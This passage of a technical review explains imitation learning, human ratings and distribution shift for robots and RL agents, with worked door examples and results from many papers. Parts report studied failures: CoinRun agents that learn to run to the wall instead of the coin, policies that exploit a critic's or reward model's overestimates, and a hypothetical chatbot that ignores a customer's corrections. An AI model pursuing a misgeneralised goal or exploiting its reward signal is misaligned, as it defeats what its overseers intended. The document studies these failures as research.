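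They then switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where success was easy to detect. But the mitt seemed to lose its shape with handling, and a fixed policy got worse over several hundred attempts in a day. After the mitt rested for several hours, the policy did as well as before. About once every 100 attempts, the mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach, so the researchers tied a string to it to let the robot pull it back. For their main real-world experiments, they settled on hanging a roll of tape and putting a nut on a peg.

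RECAP and the fleet avoided many of these problems by relying on people. During the 96-robot run, the fleet finished about 24 attempts per minute, and operators had to label every attempt, reset the scene and monitor safety. Even if an automatic reset had failed only 1% of the time, someone would have had to fix the scene after about 98 of the day's attempts.

Labelling an attempt takes less skill than showing a robot how to complete it, so removing corrections may make it easier to find enough staff, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the total hours of work. Neither project tested whether people could have achieved as much by spending the same time on demonstrations, the comparison that led Mirchandani and colleagues to favour human data. The fleet study suggests that corrections also have limits. As the researchers added robots to the HG-DAgger stage, the benefit levelled off for phone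 charging and packaging, and performance declined for stool assembly.

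## What goes wrong when an agent sees less than its teacher did?

Even flawless demonstrations and corrections can mislead an agent if the teacher relied on something the agent can't see. Suppose treasure is equally likely to be behind either of two identical doors. The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the correct door and -1 for opening the wrong one. A sign around the corner names the correct door, but going to read it reduces the reward by 0.1.

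The teacher knows where the treasure is, so it goes straight to the correct door and earns 1 every time. An agent that copies the teacher also goes straight to a door, but it has to pick one at random, so it earns (1 − 1)/2 = 0 on average. If it read the sign first, it would earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

### Why more teaching doesn't help

Suppose the agent learns from 10,000 demonstrations that all start from the same view. The teacher opens the left door in about half of them and the right door in the other half, so the best-fitting prediction is a 50% chance of each door. With only ten demonstrations, six might show the left door, and the agent would then open that door 60% of the time. Any mixture of the two doors earns 0 on average, so more data doesn't raise the agent's earnings, and none of the demonstrations shows anyone reading the sign.

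Asking the teacher to correct the agent's own behaviour, as DAgger does, may not help either. At the start of each round, the teacher always answers "left" or "right". If the agent reached the sign by accident, the teacher would choose the door the sign names, and the agent could learn to follow the sign. But the teacher would never tell the agent to go and read it, and might even correct the detour as a mistake. Corrections help only if the teacher considers what the agent doesn't know and shows it how to find out.

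### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, gave the name "imitation gap" to the difference between a teacher's policy and the policy that a student learns by copying it. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the student learns an average:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)\,\big|\,o\big].$$

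Here s is the full situation, including the hidden facts, and o is what the student observes. The student's probability for an action is the teacher's average probability for it over all the situations that look the same to the student. In the two-door example, the left door gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and reading the sign gets (0 + 0)/2 = 0. If the teacher never takes an action because it doesn't need to, the student gives that action zero probability, even if the action would help the student.

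The averaging does no harm when the teacher would act the same way in all the situations the student can't tell apart. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) likewise attributes the danger to large differences in a fully informed expert's actions between states, and gives a condition under which copying the expert works.

Weihs and colleagues measured the effect in a grid where the student had to find a goal but could see only a few squares in each direction. They varied how far the teacher could see, trained 25 students for each pairing, and tested every student on 200 rounds. Students did almost as well as possible when their teacher could see exactly as far as they could, but they were much slower when the teacher could see even slightly further. However, the most far-sighted teachers didn't always produce the worst students.

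### When an agent mistakes its own choices for the teacher's

Memory could help if the treasure stayed behind the same door for 100 rounds. An agent that remembered earlier rounds could guess once, see what was behind the door, and choose correctly from then on. It would average 0 in the first round and earn 1 in each of the others, or 0.99 per round.

An agent that learned by copying a teacher may open the same wrong door 100 times. In the demonstrations, the teacher opened the same door in every round, so the last door opened predicted the next one very well. When the agent acts alone, the last door is its own guess, but it uses that guess as if an informed teacher had made it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

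Bayes' rule shows where the error enters. After an action a and an observation o, a model of the teacher's behaviour calculates

$$P(\text{left}\mid a,o)\propto P(\text{left})\;P_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid\text{left})\;P(o\mid\text{left},a).$$

The middle factor makes the action count as evidence of where the treasure is. This is correct if the teacher chose the action. If the agent chose it without knowing where the treasure was, the action gives no information about the location, and the factor should be left out.

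Suppose the teacher opens the correct door 95% of the time, and the light is so poor that looking behind a door gives the right answer only 75% of the time. The agent picks a door at random, opens the left one, and sees nothing.

- Without the middle factor, the weights are 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for left and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for right, so the probability of left falls to 25%.
- With it, the weights are 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.119 and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.75 ≈ 0.019, so the probability of left rises to 86%.

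If the agent opens the left door once more and still sees nothing, the mistaken calculation gives a probability of about 98%. Counting the agent's own choice as evidence multiplies the odds by 19, while seeing nothing only divides them by 3, so the agent becomes more confident with each failure.

Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with five slot-machine levers, one of which paid out more often than the others. They built a model of an expert who pulled the best lever 60% of the time, then let the model choose for 20 rounds. In two of the three runs where the model treated its own past actions as evidence, it mostly kept pulling a wrong lever. In all three runs where it didn't, it tried several levers and came to favour the best one. They also imagined a fast-food chatbot that keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it twice, because its own earlier answers are still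 in the conversation.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues ran a similar test in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), with 100 runs of 2,000 steps per setting. A learner that copied from recordings sometimes matched the expert, but sometimes repeated its first random choice indefinitely, so it was right only one time in five. A small change in how often the expert erred or the feedback was wrong could turn success into failure. Experts who made more mistakes were safer to copy, partly because their actions were weaker evidence about the best lever.

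The same problem appeared in a simulated running task. The expert knew the target speed, but the learner could tell only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a behaviour-cloning policy the last five time steps made it perform worse, even though those steps contained the information it needed. Engineers working on self-driving cars had reported similar failures, where a policy with memory kept steering or braking as before.

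### When interaction lets the agent catch up

DAgger removes this error, although it can't teach the agent to read the sign. If the agent opens the left door and the treasure is on the right, the informed teacher says "right" for the next round. The training data then contain wrong choices followed by correct ones, so the agent can no longer predict the teacher by repeating its last choice and has to use what it saw behind the door. In the running task, adding memory didn't cause the same sharp decline under DAgger, and eventually helped the agent predict the teacher's actions.

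This requires a teacher who knows the hidden fact and can respond to the agent's own choices. Recorded demonstrations can't replace such a teacher, even if they include every possible sequence of events. If a recording starts with the right-hand door, the treasure was probably on the right. The recording doesn't show what the teacher would have said if the agent had opened that door while the treasure was on the left. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. They also noted that self-delusion hardly matters where the observations quickly reveal the hidden fact.

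Swamy and colleagues worked out when a student can eventually match a better-informed teacher. The hidden fact must stay the same for long enough, and the student's history must reveal it. The student must also be able to recover from the mistakes that it makes before it knows. For a student that trains on its own behaviour, the long-run average gap in reward is then at most

$$\varepsilon H,$$

where ε is the error that remains in matching the teacher after a long history, and H is the most that recovering from one mistake can cost. If ε shrinks to zero, so does the gap. For a student trained only on recordings, the corresponding bound adds up the errors from every step, so early mistakes may never stop mattering.

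The 100-round game meets these conditions if each look behind a door is reliable. The agent's first guess puts it 1 behind the teacher on average, or 0.01 per round. If the treasure moved every round, earlier rounds wouldn't help. If a wrong door locked behind the agent, it would learn where the treasure was too late to use the information. An agent that matches the teacher in the long run can still improve, since reading the sign once would reduce its average loss from 0.01 to 0.001 per round.

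A designer may be able to check in advance whether imitation is possible when the expert and the learner observe different things, such as when a driver hears car horns but the learner has only video. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for this check.

### Showing the teacher only what the agent sees

A simpler remedy is to hide the treasure from the teacher too. It must then read the sign, so the demonstrations show the teacher reading the sign and then choosing a door. An agent that copies them can earn 0.9. The agent needs memory if it can't see the sign from the doors, because after walking back it sees exactly what it saw at the start.

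In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer team at AgiBot tested this with a two-armed robot. The robot had to pick up a block with whichever arm was closer, but the block was outside its initial view. The team trained the same kind of policy on three sets of demonstrations and ran each resulting policy through 30 trials.

| What the operator could see and knew | In the robot's view before the choice of arm? | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
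|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly | No | 50% | 33% |
| Saw only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | No | 53% | 40% |
| Saw only the robot's view and leaned the robot over to look | Yes | 100% | 60% |

The second row shows that giving the operator the robot's view isn't enough if they know the answer from elsewhere. In the first two conditions, the policy chose the correct arm at about the rate expected by chance, as the averaging result predicts. Looking first eliminated errors in choosing the arm, but the robot still failed to move the block in 40% of trials, so it had other problems. The experiment covered one task and one type of policy.

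In tasks where the robot can often see what it needs, an operator's extra knowledge is less damaging but can still hurt training. Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, trained small wheeled robots to push 28 boxes into a hole. An operator drove one robot at a time, watching either the whole floor or only the live picture from the robot's camera. All the policies they evaluated did substantially better when trained on data from the camera-only sessions, even though the operator could plan less well in those sessions.

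Matsumoto and colleagues also tripled the amount of data from the operator who could see everything, from about one hour to three. This improved some policies, especially when 20 robots shared the floor, but it gave only limited gains to policies trained among moving robots. The researchers concluded that improving how the data is collected might be more promising than collecting more of it. Each result was an average of only three runs.

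Hiding information from the teacher can help even if the agent sees everything. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to steer a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. For some demonstrations, software covered the hole in the operator's camera view, so the operator had to feel around for the right position. The recordings used for training still showed the hole.

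After training on square and star-shaped pegs, the robot that had copied fully sighted operators inserted a plus-shaped peg in 20% of attempts and an elliptical one in 17%. The robot that had copied blindfolded operators succeeded in 100% and 96% of attempts, respectively. The blindfolded operators had demonstrated how to search for a fit, rather than just how to insert two particular shapes as the sighted operators had.

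Extra practice time doesn't seem to explain the advantage. In a maze game, the researchers collected more than twice as many demonstrations from sighted players to match the total number of steps taken by blindfolded ones. The resulting policy still did poorly in new mazes. Their theory gives a reason: part of the error on new tasks grows with

$$\sqrt{I/m},$$

where m is the number of different tasks demonstrated and I measures how much the demonstrator knows about which task they are in. Halving I reduces this part of the error as much as doubling m.

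A blindfold can also hide too much. When Zisselman and colleagues added heavy visual noise instead of covering the hole, operators completed only 58% of their demonstrations. The robot then succeeded with the plus-shaped peg 21% of the time, about the same as with no blindfold, compared with 96% under moderate noise. The right amount of noise depends on the task, and the researchers had no general method for finding it.

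Other projects record where the operator looks, so the policy can learn to direct its own camera. *Vision in Action* (2025) gives the operator the robot's view through a virtual-reality headset, and *ActiveUMI* (2025) records the operator's head movements along with their hand movements. The method in *Learning to See While Learning to Act* (2026) adjusts the camera's viewpoint as the policy computes its next action. In all three, looking is part of the task, so a demonstration can include moving the camera to find needed information.

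### Learning from the agent's own results

If nobody can hide the treasure from the teacher, the agent can still learn from its own earnings. Reinforcement learning compares an average of 0 for guessing with 0.9 for reading the sign and following it, so it will come to favour reading. It will also stop if reading is no longer worthwhile. If the sign is right with probability q and costs c to read, following it earns

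$$q-(1-q)-c=2q-1-c.$$

If reading a sign reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, a sign that is right 80% of the time is worth reading because the agent earns 0.5, but a sign that is right 52% of the time is not worth reading.

The agent has to try reading the sign before it can discover this, and earlier imitation can make it less likely to try. If a copied policy goes to the sign once in 1,000 rounds, the agent will need about that many rounds to try it once. Weihs and colleagues built a harsher version called Poisoned Doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a fixed code that the agent must discover. One of the other doors gives a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door gives the reward of 2 and always opens it.

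With four doors, a student that copies this teacher picks one of three doors at random and averages (2 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67. To do better, it must stop copying and find the code by chance, which would take about 10,000 attempts for a four-digit code. In the experiments, methods that only imitated scored −0.59, the usual combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17, and reinforcement learning alone scored 0.

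Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, decides in each situation how much to trust the teacher. It trains an extra copy of the policy by imitation alone and measures the distance d between the copy's choice and the teacher's. The weight on imitation is then

$$w=e^{-\alpha d},$$

and the remaining weight, 1 − w, goes to learning from reward. The constant α sets how quickly trust falls. At the start of the two-door game, the copy gives each door a probability of 0.5 while the teacher is certain. The KL divergence between them is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so with α = 4 the weight on imitation is only 1/16. After the agent has read the sign, the copy can predict the teacher exactly, so d is 0 and the weight is 1. The agent can therefore learn from the teacher how to use the sign, and from its earnings whether to read it.

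ADVISOR scored 1 in Poisoned Doors, the best possible result for an agent that doesn't know which door gives a reward of 2. In a more realistic test, where an agent had to reach a given point in a simulated building, it succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. It also learned faster when the task was to find a named type of object, but reinforcement learning alone had a slightly higher final success rate, 31.6% against 29.9%.

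ADVISOR needs a reward from the environment. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead combines demonstrations with a prior assumption about the penalty for exploring, which the demonstrations don't reveal. In the two-door game, someone would have to estimate the penalty for reading the sign.

In simulation, designers often train a teacher that sees every hidden fact, then train a student to copy it from camera images or other limited observations. This can be much easier than training the student from scratch. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, compared the two approaches on simulated walking tasks and found that the better choice depended on how random the hidden dynamics were. They also found that the best teacher wasn't always one trained for the student's exact conditions, since adding extra noise to the teacher's movements during its training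 could produce a better student.

### A critic that knows where the treasure is

Designers can also give the hidden facts to the critic, while the policy sees only its own observations. After training, the policy runs without the critic, so it doesn't need the hidden facts.

An informed critic avoids the teacher's problem because it scores actions instead of recommending one. If the treasure is on the left, opening the left door is worth 1, opening the right door is worth −1, and reading the sign is worth 0.9 if the agent then follows it. If the treasure is on the right, the values of the two doors swap, and reading the sign is still worth 0.9. The policy can't tell these cases apart, so its updates average the values, which gives 0 for each door and 0.9 for reading the sign. Averaging the teacher's recommended actions over the same two cases gives a policy that opens each door half the time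 and never reads the sign.

The critic must also know what the agent knows. Suppose that its only input is the location of the treasure. The treasure doesn't move when the agent reads the sign, so this critic gives the same value v before and after. If training relies on the critic's estimates, reading appears to change the agent's prospects by

$$-0.1+v-v=-0.1,$$

which makes it look like a pure waste. A critic that also receives the agent's memory can tell that the agent's prospects were 0 before reading and 1 afterwards, so it credits reading with −0.1 + 1 − 0 = 0.9. It must also estimate the value of the agent's own policy, because a critic trained on the teacher's behaviour would assume that the agent will open the correct door without help.

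### What GUIDE's trainers could see

The trainers in GUIDE gave ratings, which are more like a critic's values than a teacher's actions. But a trainer who knows where the treasure is might still disapprove of looking for it. Suppose a trainer rates the correct door 1, the wrong door −1 and the trip to the sign −1, and the software adds these ratings to the game's points. Guessing still averages 0. Reading the sign earns −0.1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0.9, so the agent should still read it. If the trip takes three steps and the trainer rates each one −1, the total falls to −1.1 and the agent should guess instead. A TAMER agent, which considers only the next rating, would avoid the sign even if the trip took one step.

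GUIDE's learned rating model would also keep rating the detour poorly after the trainer leaves. The model uses the same image encoder as the policy, so it has no access to anything that only the trainer saw. Before the agent reads the sign, the model can only predict the average rating for each door, which is 0. But the trainer dislikes the detour in every round, so the model would learn to predict those low ratings accurately.

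The real trainers probably saw roughly what the agent saw. The CREW platform offers several camera views, including one that shows the whole maze, but Zhang and colleagues used the accumulated partial view for the agents in their benchmark. They write that people and agents "share the same input modality", which could mean the same view or just that both used images. They told trainers in the instructions that the agent starts with a limited view and that shadow covers the rest of the map. The GUIDE paper describes the trainer as observing the agent's state and action. Neither paper explicitly describes what was on the trainer's screen.

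GUIDE's agents had an early lead in exploring the maze, which would also be surprising if their trainers had disapproved of such detours. This isn't conclusive, because a trainer who could see the treasure might have approved of every step towards it, and those steps uncover the maze too.

Even when the trainers saw the same screen as the seeker, they could remember more of the game. The seeker received only the three most recent frames, each reduced to 100 by 100 pixels. The accumulated map preserved the walls it had found, but a trainer could also remember where the hider had disappeared several seconds earlier and rate the seeker for heading there. The seeker and the model that later replaced the trainer might be unable to connect such a rating to anything in their input.

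Because CREW offers a choice of views, it would be fairly easy to test directly how a trainer's extra knowledge affects an agent. Half the trainers could see the whole maze and half only the agent's partial map, while the agents' view stayed the same. Comparing the agents after the trainers left would show how much the extra knowledge helps or harms them. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

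## How does an agent cope with conditions that its training did not cover?

Even an agent that sees as much as its teacher did will eventually meet conditions that its training didn't include. The floor may be wetter, the load heavier or the hider harder to fool. Researchers call this difference between training and later use a distribution shift. Varied training can prepare an agent for some shifts. The agent has to notice the others itself and then adjust or ask for help, because nobody is correcting it anymore.

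### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | Can varied training prepare the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| New layout | A maze the seeker has never seen | Yes, with enough different layouts |
| New physics | A heavier load or an oily floor | Mostly within the range that designers simulate |
| New behaviour by others | A hider that waits in corners | Only if training included similar opponents |
| Slow drift | Worn grippers, hot motors | For a while, until the wear exceeds the trained range |
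| A changed task | The owner now wants the hider followed, not caught | Only if the agent receives the task as an input and has practised many tasks |

Layouts are the easiest conditions to cover in training because software can generate them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. With enough levels and training time, agents learned to play almost optimally on every level the software could produce.

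Designers treat physics similarly. They vary friction, mass and motor strength at random in a simulator, a method called domain randomization, and hope that the real robot falls within the range. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* that this covers only the variations that someone thought of and could simulate accurately. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) note in *RMA* that a policy also tends to be too cautious when it has to tolerate every condition without knowing which one it faces.

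Drift is hard to handle because conditions on any single day do not look new. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives changes in ground friction, heating motors and mechanical wear as examples, and describes learned policies as typically robust only within the conditions of their training. If the task itself changes, an agent trained to find something in mazes cannot learn that its owner now wants something else, however varied the training mazes were.

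### A visible world that the agent can't read

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) identifies a subtler problem caused by limited training. For example, a robot might practise in a building where the pattern on each door determines which of two keys opens it. Anyone who knew the code could read the answer off the door. The robot practises on a few hundred doors until it always picks the right key. When it reaches a door with a new pattern, there is a 60% chance, given its experience, that the brass key is right and a 40% chance that the steel key is.

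The robot has learned to choose a key from the pattern alone. The pattern doesn't change when a key fails, so the robot keeps trying the brass key. It gets in at once 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time it never gets in. A robot that switches keys after a failure always gets in.

| Policy | In by the second try | Average failed tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the brass key | 60% | Unlimited, because 40% of runs never end |
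| Pick a key at random each time, 50/50 | 75% | 1 |
| Pick at random, 55% brass and 45% steel | 76% | 0.98 |
| Try brass, then steel | 100% | 0.4 |

The third row is the best that a robot without memory can do. Ghosh and colleagues showed that such a policy should choose each option in proportion to the square root of its probability:

$$\pi(a)\propto\sqrt{p(a)}.$$

Randomness keeps the robot from getting stuck for ever, but remembering one failed key is worth much more.

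The robot had no reason to learn to switch keys during training, because its first choice on the practice doors was always right. A teacher who knew which key opened each door wouldn't have shown it how to switch, either.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the situation as a POMDP in which the hidden fact is which environment the agent is in. If P(M | D) is the probability of environment M given the training data D, the average return of a policy in use is

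$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

Standard training looks for the best policy in a single estimated environment, but that policy can do arbitrarily badly on average across the environments the agent might face. The policy with the best average may even take actions that are not the best choice in any one environment. In the researchers' example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. A map identifies their enclosure in every zoo, while looking through the windows works 95% of the time. The robot has learned the training zoos' maps perfectly, so following the map is always better there. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows in a new zoo.

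An experiment with pictures of clothing produced the same failure as in the door example. The agent had to name the item in each picture, trying again until it answered correctly, and lost a point for each wrong answer. On new pictures, a standard learner either answered correctly on the first try or repeated the same mistake. One modified version guessed at random after an error, and another ruled out answers it had already tried. Both scored the same as the standard learner in training and did better on new pictures.

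For larger problems, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels. They penalised each policy for disagreeing with a combined policy, which kept any action that at least one of the four favoured. After training on 200 levels per game, this method beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's performance on new mazes fell as training continued and ended below that of the random policy it had started from.

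### How a capable agent can pursue the wrong goal

The robot at the door fails because it doesn't know the code. An agent can also act skilfully and still fail if its training has taught it to pursue the wrong goal.

In the original CoinRun, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that were trained on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps and then tested with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to new conditions but its intended goal doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which people give the system an imperfect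 version of what they want. The CoinRun failure was not misspecification, because the reward correctly gave points only for the coin.

Success rates can hide the problem, since an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. Without the baseline figure, a reader might conclude that the standard agent was looking for coins and sometimes missing them.

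A little variety of the right kind in training greatly helped agents cope with new coin positions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. Mazes required more variety. Mice that had learned to find cheese near one corner kept using that location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

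Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so in all 114 cases, although the critic typically gave the highest value to the position just before the wall. Neither the policy nor the critic had learned much about the coin; the policy had learned to go right, and the critic had learned to value the wall.

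It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another, and tested each on hundreds of pairs of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of pairs.

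Brown and Young's agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. An agent that learns first from a person and then from a score might likewise keep a mistaken early aim. This is a guess, because Brown and Young didn't use human trainers.

### Ratings that fit both goals

More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have corrected the CoinRun agents. Let C be the goal of collecting the coin and E the goal of reaching the end. After ratings D, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them as

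$$\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(E\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid E)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(E)}.$$

If the coin is always at the end, a trainer who cares about the coin and one who cares about the end would give the same ratings. The ratings are then equally likely under either goal, so the odds between the two goals stay the same however many ratings there are. The starting odds depend on the network and the training method, which may make "go right" easier to learn than "reach the coin".

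Suppose the trainer watches one level in which the coin is in the middle and the agent runs past it. A trainer who cares about the coin criticises this with probability 0.9, and one who cares only about reaching the end does so with probability 0.1. A single criticism therefore multiplies the odds that the trainer cares about the coin by nine.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals make the same policies optimal in every training situation, training may produce an agent that pursues either one, and the wrong one can lead to very poor results elsewhere. Ratings can reveal slightly more about the intended goal than optimal behavior does, because people also rate mistakes. An agent that reached the end but jumped over the coin would presumably get a low rating from someone who cared about coins. But a skilled agent seldom makes that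 mistake, and a reward model trained on the ratings will leave the goal just as ambiguous as the ratings do.

Sometimes too few training levels reveal whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a mouse whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner still earns about 99% of the available reward, and training may not improve it further. To avoid this problem, ordinary training on varied levels needed about 10% of the levels to be revealing in two of the three games studied, and about 1% in the third.

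Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level θ and the return the policy gets there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

The corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret in 99% of the mazes and a lot in the rest. A second program searches for levels with high regret and trains the mouse on those more often. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels were revealing, while ordinary training failed.

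The method needs a correct reward in the revealing levels, a way to find or create those levels, and an estimate of the best possible return. In a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor. Human trainers could apply the same idea by spending their limited time on situations where two plausible goals call for different actions.

### Working out the conditions from recent experience

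Once an agent is in use, it can sometimes infer what has changed from how its body and surroundings respond. If a robot commands its knee to move ten degrees and the knee moves only eight, the robot may be carrying a load.

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), by Kumar and colleagues, lets a four-legged robot adapt to new conditions by estimating them as it walks. In simulation, the robot's walking policy receives eight numbers that summarise 17 values, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor. The real robot can't measure all these values, so a second network learns to estimate the summary from the last half second of movements and commands. This network trains on walks in which the policy used the network's own estimates, including the poor early ones, much as DAgger collects data in situations that the learner's mistakes lead to. On the real robot, the weights of both networks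 stay fixed, and the robot adapts by updating its estimate about ten times a second.

In simulated tests with changing conditions, RMA succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained only to be robust and 76.2% for one that received the true summary. A version that estimated the 17 facts directly succeeded 56.5% of the time, so the robot did better when it estimated only what affected its movements.

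The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs, with its feet wrapped in plastic. It carried 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although the loads in simulation had been no heavier than 6 kilograms. It never fell on sand or mud, but managed the steps on a hiking trail only 70% of the time. It sometimes fell at sudden drops or when rocks blocked several of its legs. The robot had no camera, so it could respond to a step only after its foot had gone over the edge.

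Half a second of memory may be enough to detect a slip, but not to discover how to walk with a different body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended the memory to about 18 seconds and carried it over from one attempt to the next. They trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots, which differed so much that the policy had to learn how to identify its own body. Adapting through memory of recent events, while the weights stay the same, is called in-context learning.

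A physical four-legged robot with a locked knee tipped forwards, then learned within two or three seconds to walk on its other three legs. After the researchers cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it learned to move forward by swinging its thighs widely. A two-legged version without ankle motors fell in its first trial and walked stably by its third. The researchers did not report success rates for these demonstrations. In simulation, five seconds of practice raised the score on one difficult robot from 0.87 to 0.96, where 1 means reaching the goal.

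Memory alone isn't enough for an agent to cope with unfamiliar conditions. After the same training, a GRU, an older type of recurrent network, scored an average of 0.37 across ten robots, compared with LocoFormer's 0.96 before any practice. LocoFormer also took about 500 times as much computing as a policy for one robot, and it depended on designers being able to generate a wide range of bodies.

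*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a real robot that explicitly estimates physical properties of its body, which engineers may prefer because they can read the estimates during a trial. With a 5-kilogram load or a leg that could barely bend, the robot walked further than it did without adaptation, but it still failed occasionally in the most extreme settings.

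For robots that handle objects, *Retrieve-then-Steer* (2026) keeps a vision-language-action model frozen and adds a growing memory of the robot's successes. A pretrained critic identifies which stretches of behaviour made progress, so no person has to label them, and the system uses these stretches to steer later attempts. However, if the critic wrongly marks a bad grasp as progress, the robot may reuse it.

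### Changing the policy during use

If none of the agent's learned responses is good enough, its weights may have to change. But without a trainer or a reward, it is hard to tell which changes are improvements.

Alfarra and colleagues use the critic left over from training. Their method, TEMPO, keeps the critic frozen and adjusts the policy to increase

$$Q\big(o,\pi(o)\big)+\lambda\,H\big(Z(o,\pi(o))\big),$$

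averaged over a small memory of observations. Q is the critic's estimate of the value of the policy's action. Z is the full range of outcomes that the critic predicts, H measures how spread out those predictions are, and λ sets how much the spread counts. The memory favours observations with low predicted value, since those are where the robot is probably in trouble.

Severe shifts could make the updates unstable without the H term and the selective memory, because the policy can exploit a critic's overestimates just as it can exploit a reward model's. The H term discourages actions for which the critic's confidence is very high, because that confidence may be misplaced.

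TEMPO improved walking in several simulated robots and in a real four-legged robot with a 2- or 3-kilogram weight on one leg. The paper gives the largest improvement as 80% in its abstract but 50% in its introduction. The starting policies had trained on flat ground without domain randomization, so more varied training might have achieved some of the same gains in advance. The critic may also have learned the wrong goal. For example, updating a CoinRun agent with its own critic would only make it better at reaching the wall.

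Another substitute for reward is an estimate of progress. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use a pretrained model that looks at the camera images and the instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The reward for each step is the change in that estimate:

$$r_t=p_t-p_{t-1}.$$

The robot can learn during an attempt. In simulated tests that varied the positions of the robot and the objects, average success rose from 36.4% to 39.8% for one model and from 14.0% to 16.1% for another. The first model's largest gain, from 36.3% to 42.9%, came when the researchers moved the object during the attempt.

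The method uses only the immediate change in progress, so it can penalise a robot for letting go of a badly held cup to get a better grip.

An update to a robot's policy affects its next action before anyone knows whether the update was good. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps proposed updates separate from the policy that controls the robot, checks each one against what the cameras record next, and adopts it only if the evidence supports it. The adaptation can be reversed, but some of the robot's actions may be permanent, and Luo and colleagues point out that restoring earlier software doesn't repair a damaged object. VANE's gains varied with the task and the robot.

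Learning from more real experience can produce larger changes but takes longer. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a system that starts retraining when it detects an unfamiliar event. A simulated four-legged robot took about four minutes to regain a stable walk, and it tripped repeatedly and sometimes fell during that time. A physical model car took about eight minutes to adjust after moving from simulation.

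*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapted a robot's policy to each new condition using about half an hour of real movement. The researchers used this data to correct a learned model of the robot's physics, then let the policy practise inside that model. The original policy had failed every trial with a 15-kilogram load and every trial on oiled ground. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oiled ground. The improvement is clear, but five trials are too few to establish the exact success rates, since a robot that succeeds 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing five in a row.

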